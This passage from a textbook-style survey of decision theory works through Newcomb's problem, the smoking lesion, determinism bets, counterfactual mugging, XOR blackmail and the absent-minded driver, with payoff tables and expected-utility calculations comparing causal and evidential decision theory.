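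The passenger comparison leaves out the difference between predicting an outcome and deciding on it, which Hieronymi (2026) explains in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society. A tennis player can come to believe that she will lose a match by considering her opponent's strength, or by considering a bribe and deciding to lose. She reaches the same belief either way, but her opponent's strength helps her answer whether she will lose, while the bribe helps her answer whether to lose.

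Evidence that someone will do something, however strong, cannot replace her decision to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime, and she fully believes them. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to walk, and she will decide to because she wants some air or exercise, not because the evidence shows that she will.

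Hieronymi argues that someone can sensibly make a decision while being certain how it will come out. She thinks the many philosophers who have denied this confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever she does, so she has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner while knowing that it depends entirely on her decision.

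One could object that she is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with the example of a woman whose closest friend predicts that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgment and believes the prediction, although she has not yet worked through her reasons. As she works through them and sees why she should adopt, she will become more confident in the prediction. She does not need to forget it to decide.

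Predictions of one's own bad behaviour are more troublesome. Stephen White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reasons that he will betray his friend's secret eventually, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. His betrayal may be predictable, but it still depends on his choice, and Hieronymi thinks he should not be moved by the temptation he disapproves of. His reasoning could be acceptable if he revealed the secret now because he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would cause much more harm.

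### One box or two

Sometimes an act provides evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. One example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

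| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Savage requires states to be both causally and probabilistically independent of the agent's choice. The contents of the opaque box meet the first requirement, since she can't affect them now, but not the second, because her choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did. It is therefore unclear which probabilities to use in the expected utility formula.

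Evidential decision theory (EDT) selects the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. It uses the probability of each state given the act:

$$EU_{E}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

An evidentialist takes one box because it has the higher expected payoff. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

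Causal decision theory (CDT) selects the act whose effects are best in expectation. When the states are facts that the act can't influence, it uses their probabilities without conditioning on the act:

$$EU_{C}(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If $q$ is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth \$1,000,000$q$ and taking both is worth \$1,000,000$q$ + \$1,000. Taking both is worth \$1,000 more whatever $q$ is, so a causalist takes both. In the doctor's case, the two formulas give the same result because her choice of treatment gives her no new evidence about the illness.

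The usual argument for taking one box is that evidentialists, who do so, almost always leave with the million, while causalists, who take both, almost never do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) call this the "why ain'cha rich" argument in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Causalists reply that the predictor has arranged to reward people who will choose badly. They argue that everyone who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both, and that a friend who could see into both boxes would have wanted them to do so.

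Gallow isolates the disagreement with an example of two boxes that have equal contents. If the predictor forecast that the agent would choose the left-hand box, both contain $100. If it forecast the right-hand box, both contain $10. The predictor is certain to be right. Choosing the left-hand box would therefore show that both boxes contain $100 rather than $10, so an evidentialist would pay almost $90 to choose it. Someone who could see the money would think she was wasting that $90, since the right-hand box has the same contents and is free. Gallow thinks the left-hand box is attractive only because people confuse controlling a belief with controlling a fact.

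### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT replaces the predictor with an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

Suppose 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. The probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 for a smoker and 0.108 for a non-smoker. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000 and abstaining is worth $892,000, so she should abstain. By the causal formula, she should smoke, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion. Most people side with the causalist here. Abstaining would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking and spare her evidence that she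 has the lesion, but it would not change whether she has it.

Evidentialists often reply that she has misjudged the evidence. The lesion affects her choice by making her want to smoke, and she can notice how much she wants to. Once she has taken that desire into account, lighting a cigarette may tell her nothing more about the lesion, in which case EDT permits smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It works as long as the lesion doesn't also influence her final choice in some way she can't notice.

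The case also shows that merely listing possible worlds is not enough to choose well, because the agent needs to know what would happen if she acted differently. Imagine a second population with the same proportions of smokers and cancer patients, in which smoking causes the cancer. A list that recorded only who smokes, who falls ill and how often would be identical for both populations, but in the second the agent should not smoke.

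### Could anyone build Newcomb's problem?

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a modest version of Newcomb's problem is feasible, though many philosophers have dismissed the problem as science fiction. With these sums of money, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't have to be right 99% of the time. It could exceed 50.05% by examining people and using ordinary statistical patterns.

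The predictor must still fill the boxes before the participant has ample time to think, because her deliberation might otherwise influence the forecast. Forecasts must also be about equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. A predictor who always forecast "two boxes" would be right 90% of the time if 90% of people took two, but wrong about everyone who took one. Nothing the participant knows about herself, such as an early inclination to take one box, should change how accurate she expects the forecast to be.

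Neal argues that taking both boxes is right in these realistic cases. The forecast is not mysterious, and the participant can see that a statistical pattern among other people doesn't let her affect what is in her own box. An evidentialist can still reply that people who take one box win more on average. If the predictor were right 60% of the time, they would average $600,000, while people who took both would average $401,000.

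Neal reaches the opposite verdict about a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, where a mind depends only on how its parts work, not on what they are made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experiences as the participant. Someone making the choice therefore couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about the real person's winnings. Taking one box then has an expected causal benefit of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, compared with 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 for taking both, so CDT also recommends one box.

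The two theories agree once the choice may be the cause of the forecast, so this argument doesn't quite show that either one is right about the original problem. The argument also works only if functionalism is true and the simulated person cares about money that someone else will receive.

### Betting on the past

The laws of nature, unlike a predictor, can't be wrong. Arif Ahmed used this to construct a bet that poses a problem for CDT. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything she does. Let $P$ be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together determine that she will not raise her arm.

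| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Kment sets out the standard causal calculation. Whether $P$ is true depends on yesterday and on the laws, which she can't affect. If its probability is $p$, raising her arm is worth 10$p$ − (1 − $p$) = 11$p$ − 1, and keeping it down is worth $p$ − 10(1 − $p$) = 11$p$ − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever $p$ is. But $P$ must be false if she raises her arm, so she is certain to lose $1, and true if she keeps it down, so she is certain to win $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down. Raising it comes out ahead in the causal calculation only because the calculation includes a $10 prize that nobody could win.

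Kment thinks causalists have misunderstood why causation matters. In his view, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't affect, and ask which act is then best. In Ahmed's bet, those facts include a link between her act and the past, because the laws guarantee that $P$ is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it. Given that link, she loses $1 if she raises her arm. More generally, Kment recommends the evidential calculation on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, and the causal one on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is.

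This theory allows someone who believes in free, undetermined choices to take both of Newcomb's boxes. But the evidential advantage of taking one box is $979,000, while the causal advantage of taking both is only $1,000. If the weight is her credence that her choice is determined, and the predictor is 99% accurate either way, a credence of just over 0.1% makes taking one box the better choice. Few causalists could accept that and still take both boxes.

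Adam Elga turned Ahmed's idea into a dilemma, and Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, reconstructs the proof. Let $D$ be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent is confident is true. Let $H$ be a description of the past that, if $D$ is true, leads to her raising her hand. She faces two separate bets:

- In the theory bet, she wins a prize for raising her hand if $D$ is true, or for keeping it down if $D$ is false. Since she is confident in $D$, it seems she should raise it.
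- In the past bet, she gets $1,000,000 if $H$ is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 for keeping her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, so a causalist should keep it down.

Elga shows that no single set of probabilities can support both choices:

1. Suppose she raises her hand. $D$ can be true only if $H$ is true as well. Call the probability that both are true $a$.
2. Suppose she keeps it down. $H$ can be true only if $D$ is false. Call the probability of this combination $d$.
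3. In the theory bet, raising her hand wins with probability $a$, and keeping it down wins with a probability of at least $d$. Raising it is better only if $a$ is greater than $d$.
4. In the past bet, keeping her hand down must be better however small the bonus is. So $H$ can't be more probable if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down. It has a probability of at least $a$ in the one case and exactly $d$ in the other, so $a$ can't be greater than $d$.

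Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT, because an agent's probabilities can change while she deliberates. Suppose a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go there. She starts out 75% sure that it forecast Hoboken. Staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans towards staying, which makes her surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, she starts with the same probabilities, but the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it forecast. This is a Newcomb problem, so she goes to Secaucus, and on the way she becomes surer that the predictor forecast Secaucus. Her probabilities when she acts therefore differ between the two problems, even though they started the same. According to Fusco, the same can happen to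 a causalist who faces Elga's two bets.

If she faced both of Elga's bets at once, the prizes would add up. Keeping her hand down would then be better in every state only if the bonus exceeded the prize in the theory bet, so CDT would not be committed in advance to keeping it down.

One drawback of the reply is that, in the example with $10 and $15, Fusco's version of CDT permits the agent to stay for the smaller sum, while an evidentialist goes to Secaucus for the larger one. The reply also doesn't remove the difficulty in Ahmed's bet, where the causal calculation favours raising the arm by $9 whatever probabilities the agent assigns as she deliberates.

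James Joyce defends CDT differently. He argues that if determinism is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, although she doesn't know which, so she doesn't really face a decision. He concludes that she can ignore the columns of the table in which the deterministic theory is true. That protects the causalist's choice in the past bet. But in the theory bet, the only column left is the one where the theory is false, so she would seem to have to bet against a theory she is confident is true.

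### Knowing how it turns out

Foreknowledge seems to revive the idle argument, because the agent now knows which outcome will occur. Gallow imagines a pauper who must fight in a battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but armour would cost his life savings. A reliable oracle, who has seen the future, tells him that he will survive. This seems to imply that he should save his money.

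Gallow resists this conclusion. The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does. If he buys the armour, it very probably saves his life. If he doesn't, he survives anyway, and buying it would have been a waste. Let survival be worth 10 and his savings 1, and let $c$ be his probability that he will buy. By Gallow's causal calculation, buying is worth 9 + $c$ and not buying is worth 11 − 9$c$, so buying is better if $c$ is above 0.2 and not buying is better if it is below. An evidentialist keeps the savings whatever $c$ is, since survival is certain either way.

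So CDT recommends whatever the pauper is already fairly confident he will do. In other cases it recommends against what the agent expects to do. In Death in Damascus, an example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he forecast the traveller would choose. The more confident the traveller is of going to one city, the better the other looks. Gallow considers this instability a flaw in CDT, because a choice should not stop being permissible just because the agent is about to make it. But the flaw also arises with ordinary forecasts, so he concludes that foreknowledge creates no new problem.

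The facts the agent should hold fixed depend on what her act can affect. Suppose the oracle reports that a fair coin will land tails, and someone offers a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. On some versions of CDT, the bet is still worth $25, because the coin has an even chance of landing heads. Gallow argues that the agent should treat tails as fixed and decline, since the bet doesn't influence the toss.

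An agent should not treat her own future choice as settled when she is deciding. If an oracle says that she will take $1 when she could have $100, she should still take the $100. She may know that she will choose badly, as someone may know that he will oversleep and miss a meeting, but she could still choose well, and then the oracle would have been wrong. Reuben Stern considers a case in which smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an agent learns from an oracle that her lungs will blacken. He thinks she may as well enjoy smoking. Gallow disagrees if nothing except smoking is likely to blacken her lungs, because by refraining she would get good evidence that the oracle was mistaken and would probably avoid the cancer.

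### Holding an arm in cold water

People sometimes choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an experiment in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, before and after exercising. The students thought they were helping with research on athletics (PsyBlog, *Self-Deception In Psychology*, 2023). Between the two immersions, the experimenters told some of them that people with healthy hearts can tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others that people with healthy hearts tolerate it for less time. On the second attempt, the students tended to shift in whichever direction they had heard was healthy, although doing so could not improve their hearts.

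Only nine of the 38 admitted trying to change their result. About 60% of those who denied it concluded they had the healthier kind of heart, compared with two of the nine who admitted it. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that people were trying to influence their diagnosis even though they could not rationally believe that a good test result would make them healthier.

The students acted like evidentialists, but EDT does not clearly support what they did. A student who knows that she kept her arm in the water to get a good result learns very little about her heart from having done so. Similarly, a smoker who has already noticed her craving may learn nothing more from lighting a cigarette. Most of the students who believed the good news did not recognise their own motive.

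Later studies support that reading. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which people tracked a dot. They argued that people deceive themselves in this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to see a deliberate action as something they merely observed. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this supposedly indicated how good their skin would be in future, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. These studies used different tasks from the cold-water experiment, so its particular figures still rest on 38 students.

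In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that unaligned voters would decide the result, and others that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. A single vote had the same negligible effect in both versions, but in the turnout version a student's own decision to vote was also a sign that like-minded people would vote. Students were more willing to vote in that version. Neal argues that a citizen who cares only about her own effect on the result should reason as he recommends in the realistic Newcomb cases and stay at home. He adds that most people who vote have other motives.

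## When does the best policy tell the agent to do what looks worse after observing?

The cautious bettor abandoned her plan because she worked with many priors. But even if an agent has a single prior and updates it perfectly, her best policy can require an act that looks worse after she observes something. Whether it does depends on the structure of her problem.

When the doctor filled in the row for result A, she ignored the worlds in which the test would give result B. That shortcut is safe under three conditions:

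- The payoff in each world depends only on the state and on what she does after the observation she receives there. What she would have done after a different observation makes no difference.
- The act she plans for an observation has no effect on whether she receives that observation.
- She meets each situation at most once.

Without the first two conditions, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s,\pi)\,u(s,o,\pi)$$

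where the chance of an observation and the utility may both depend on the whole policy. If the payoff depends only on the act she performs, $u(s,o,\pi)$ reduces to $u(\pi(o),s)$. If her policy doesn't affect what she observes, $P(o \mid s,\pi)$ is just $P(o \mid s)$. The formula is then the doctor's, and she can choose each entry separately. It still assumes one observation per world, so an agent who meets the same situation twice needs a different formula.

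Ordering a test also affects what the doctor observes, but this causes no problem because ordering the test is an earlier step in her policy. The treatment she plans for result A still doesn't affect whether she sees result A.

Economists usually study problems in which nobody forecasts the agent's policy and she has perfect recall, meaning she remembers every situation she has faced and everything she has done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, report the standard result that in such problems a plan is optimal from the start exactly when the agent, following it, never reaches a point where a different continuation would have a higher expected payoff. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a related result: if an agent is trying to succeed at a task at least once and can use any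 policy, a policy that is optimal now stays optimal after each step. If her memory is limited, an optimal policy can stop being optimal after a step.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

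| Policy for tails | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | **$4,950** |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than the policy of refusing. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

The payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, so she can't fill in her policy one row at a time. Paying on tails has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50 when the coin lands tails and an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 when it lands heads. The doctor's shortcut would leave out the $5,000. The conflict doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor were right only 51% of the time, for payers and refusers alike, the policy of paying would be worth $2,500 and refusing would be worth $2,450.

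Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should refuse to pay, according to LessWrong's entry on the problem. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist takes one box because her choice is evidence about money she hasn't yet seen. Here, paying would be evidence that the agent would have won $10,000 on heads, but she already knows that the coin landed tails. People generally agree that before the toss she should commit to paying if she can, but they disagree about whether she should pay if she made no commitment.

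Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it independently suggested a symmetric version in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | **$9,900** |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
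| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying costs her $100 whichever side of the coin she sees, and whether she receives the $10,000 depends on what she would have done had she seen the other side. An agent who compares only her remaining options therefore refuses in either case and gets nothing, while one who always pays nets $9,900 however the coin lands. In the original problem, by contrast, a payer who loses the toss ends up poorer than a refuser.

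Scott Garrabrant's card game produces the same conflict without anyone demanding money. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B knows exactly how A plays but can't see a hidden card. B states the probability that the card is high, and A loses the square of that probability in dollars. If A never shows the card, B always states 0.5 and A loses 25 cents. When A has a low card, showing it would reduce the loss to zero. But if A's policy is to show low cards, B will know that a hidden card is high, and A will lose a dollar on every high card. The average loss is then 50 cents, twice the loss from never showing.

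### When the plan affects what the agent sees

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses this version. Suppose also that the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that she would take one box on seeing the million, and that its forecast is right 99% of the time. If the million is missing, she takes the $1,000.

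| Policy on seeing the million | Chance of seeing it | Payoff if she sees it | Payoff if she doesn't | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | **$990,010** |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Once she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her another $1,000 for certain. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the payoff in each world depends only on what she does in that world. The conflict arises because planning to leave the $1,000 if she sees the million raises the probability of seeing it from 0.01 to 0.99. After she has seen it, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. EDT does so because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

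An evidentialist would therefore prefer not to look inside the second box. She expects $990,000 if it is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so before the predictor fills the boxes, she would pay up to $979,000 to keep it covered. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because they think a fully rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. Good's theorem doesn't support a claim that general. It assumes that looking leaves the probability of each state unchanged, but here the predictor fills the boxes differently for someone who will look.

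In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in a desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive, and he can't make her pay. His predictions about whether people will pay are correct 99% of the time. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

- If her policy is to pay, its expected value is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
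- If her policy is not to pay, it is 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one transparent box. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker's problem makes its expected values $990,010 and $11,000, the same as in the transparent-box problem. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker's problem has moral overtones that may influence people's intuitions. Someone could pay because she owes the driver for saving her life, but nobody owes the predictor for filling a box.

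### A letter about termites

The best policy is sometimes not to pay. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true may then send her a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, the predictor sends it only if exactly one of the following is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Philosophers call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Suppose the probability of termites is 10% and the predictor never errs.

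| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (0.1) | No termites (0.9) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | **−$100,000** |

Once the letter has arrived, the homeowner can be sure that she has no termites if she pays, and that she has them if she refuses. An evidentialist therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. But her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites, only when she gets the letter. A homeowner who would pay gets it when her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it when her house is infested. The policy of refusing therefore saves, on average, $1,000 times the probability that she has no termites.

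*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the letter as a new problem on which EDT fails. MIRI also points out that the tickle defence, the evidentialist's reply to the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help here. The homeowner can know her own mind perfectly and still learn from paying that she has no termites, because the letter guarantees that she has none if she pays.

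A causalist refuses because she can't affect the termites now. The best policy also prescribes refusing, even though her planned response helped determine whether the letter came. So the three conditions guarantee that the best policy and the best later act agree, but the two can also agree when a condition fails.

| Problem | Best policy | CDT after observing | EDT after observing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
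| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes | Take one | Take both | Take both |
| Hitchhiker | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The hitchhiker's policy is worthwhile because it gets her the lift she wants to the city. A policy of paying would only change the circumstances in which the homeowner receives a letter.

### The absent-minded driver

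The conflict can also arise without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

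He can't plan to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he must do the same thing every time, his best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. But once he reaches an exit while following this plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan.

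He can do better by leaving the decision to chance. Suppose he continues with probability $p$ at each exit. He gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomising never beats the best fixed plan in ordinary problems, but it does here because it gives him some chance of acting differently at two exits that he can't tell apart.

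Now he is at an exit. Under his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. If he made the trip many times, three fifths of the exits he met would be first exits. He therefore believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. Suppose he uses this belief to choose a new probability $p$ for this exit and any later one. The value of $p$ now appears to be

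$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(4 - 3p)$$

The first bracket is the value of the whole drive, and the second is the value from the second exit on. The total reaches its maximum of 1.8 at $p = 1/3$, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. So he wants to continue less often than he planned, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and has learned nothing since.

If he continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, his expected payoff would be only 1. The calculation goes wrong because his belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit comes from the old plan. A driver who continues a third of the time should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit. With that belief he would want to continue half the time, and then, after updating his belief again, 5/12 of the time. These revisions converge to 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein show is the only probability he would not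 want to revise. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could expect from the plan he made in the bar.

### Changing one turn or both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there, not what he will do or has already done at the other exit. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit and decide what to do at this one.

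| | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he may turn off at the next one. The two acts are equally good, so any other probability of turning off would look just as good at this exit as the one he planned, and he has no reason either to follow his plan or to depart from it.

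The balance holds only at 2/3. If he continues with probability $q$ at the other exit, continuing here is better than turning off by

$$\frac{4-6q}{1+q}$$

as the LessWrong page *absentminded driver* calculates. The numerator is the slope of $V$, the value of the plan as seen from the bar, and the denominator is the average number of exits he meets. At the best plan the slope is zero, so a change at one exit gains nothing. If he would otherwise continue too often, he should turn off here, and if he would continue too rarely, he should continue.

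In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the driver might reason as Aumann and colleagues recommend, but deny that he must. He will face the same situation at the next exit, with the same information and reasons, so he need not assume that a change of mind now tells him nothing about what he will do then. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two sensible principles: that an agent should keep to an optimal plan unless her information or preferences change, and that she should maximise her expected payoff given her current beliefs. They regard commitment to the best plan as the right rule of behaviour, but offer no firm view on how to resolve the conflict. They also note that "being at the second exit" is not a state in Savage's sense, because it depends on what the driver did at the first.

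This disagreement resembles the one between CDT and EDT. Aumann and colleagues ask what the driver's present act can cause, while Piccione and Rubinstein ask what it implies about his other act. But treating a choice as evidence about both exits isn't enough to reach 1/3. To reach it, the driver must also apply his new rule to the exit ahead while assuming that he used the old one at any exit behind him, which is hard to defend if he reasons the same way at both.

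Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues and modelled the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this adds a solution in which one agent always turns off and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The real driver can't use that solution because it requires following two different rules.

Aumann and colleagues' solution also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. He could instead take the probability of each complete trip and divide it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. With $p = 2/3$, he then believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

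That way of forming beliefs makes an agent vulnerable to bad bets. Suppose a coin toss sends her along a road with one stop or a road with two, and she can't tell the stops apart. Using this method, she thinks at every stop that she is equally likely to be on either road. She will therefore accept a bet that pays her $1.10 on the short road and costs her $1 on the long one. If someone offers her the bet at every stop, she gains $1.10 on the short road and loses $2 on the long one, an average loss of 45 cents.

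Counting stops, as the driver did when he arrived at 3/5, avoids this loss but has a strange consequence. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, which turns off at each exit with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the chance that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger should put that chance at 1/3, even though he already knew he would reach an exit. He should therefore refuse to pay $30 before the trip for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits, but buy the same ticket at an exit.

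Both answers are right. A passenger who buys a ticket at every exit holds two whenever the car passes both. His expected gain is $5, while a single ticket bought at the start has an expected loss of $5. The driver's figures differ for the same reason. His plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit, because assessing it at every exit counts the longer trips twice. The difference therefore gives him no reason to abandon the plan.

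### Could the agent be inside the forecast?

Since a causalist who considers only her present turn can keep to the best plan on the motorway, perhaps she can keep to it with predictors too. Neal argued that someone facing a nearly perfect predictor can't rule out being a simulation that the predictor is running. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far beliefs of this kind can take CDT. ("Anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several possible observers one is.)

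One argument starts with a predictor that is right 75% of the time in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A policy of taking one box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes one. If she counts possible copies of herself as the driver counts exits, she has a one-third chance of being the simulation. Taking one box then has an expected causal benefit of about $333,000 from filling the box and an expected cost of about $667 from leaving the $1,000 behind, so CDT recommends taking one box.

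In the general model, other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin who thinks as the agent does, act with probabilities that depend on her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that if this dependence is smooth enough to have a slope at every point, the agent can always adopt beliefs about where she is under which CDT permits the best policy. The more strongly a part of the world responds to her policy, the more weight she gives to being that part, even if no one is running a simulation. As with the driver, the causal benefit of a single act is then proportional to the slope of the policy's value.

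But a policy with zero slope is not necessarily good. In one of their examples, Dorothea must choose whether to cooperate with a twin who reasons much as she does. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. CDT permits this policy. It also permits never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and is worth about 1.68.

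The method also has a limit that no reasonable choice of beliefs can remove. Suppose a predictor rewards an agent only if she is certain to take one box. Its response then jumps from a reward to nothing once there is any chance that she will take two, instead of changing gradually. Cooper and colleagues prove that, when such jumps are possible, there is a problem with only one best policy, and CDT rejects that policy under any reasonable beliefs about where the agent is. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent takes seriously the possibility that she is the copy whenever an exact copy of her may exist, and gives no weight to situations that couldn't arise under her policy.

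For counterfactual mugging, the approach requires the agent to doubt what she is told. Suppose that, when the coin lands heads, the predictor forecasts her choice by simulating her being told that it landed tails. On hearing "tails", she should think it equally likely that she is the real agent and that she is the simulation. If she cares about the real agent's winnings, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. The conflict disappears because she hasn't learned that the coin landed tails. An agent who is sure it landed tails still faces the choice between losing $100 and losing nothing.

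### Agents that forget

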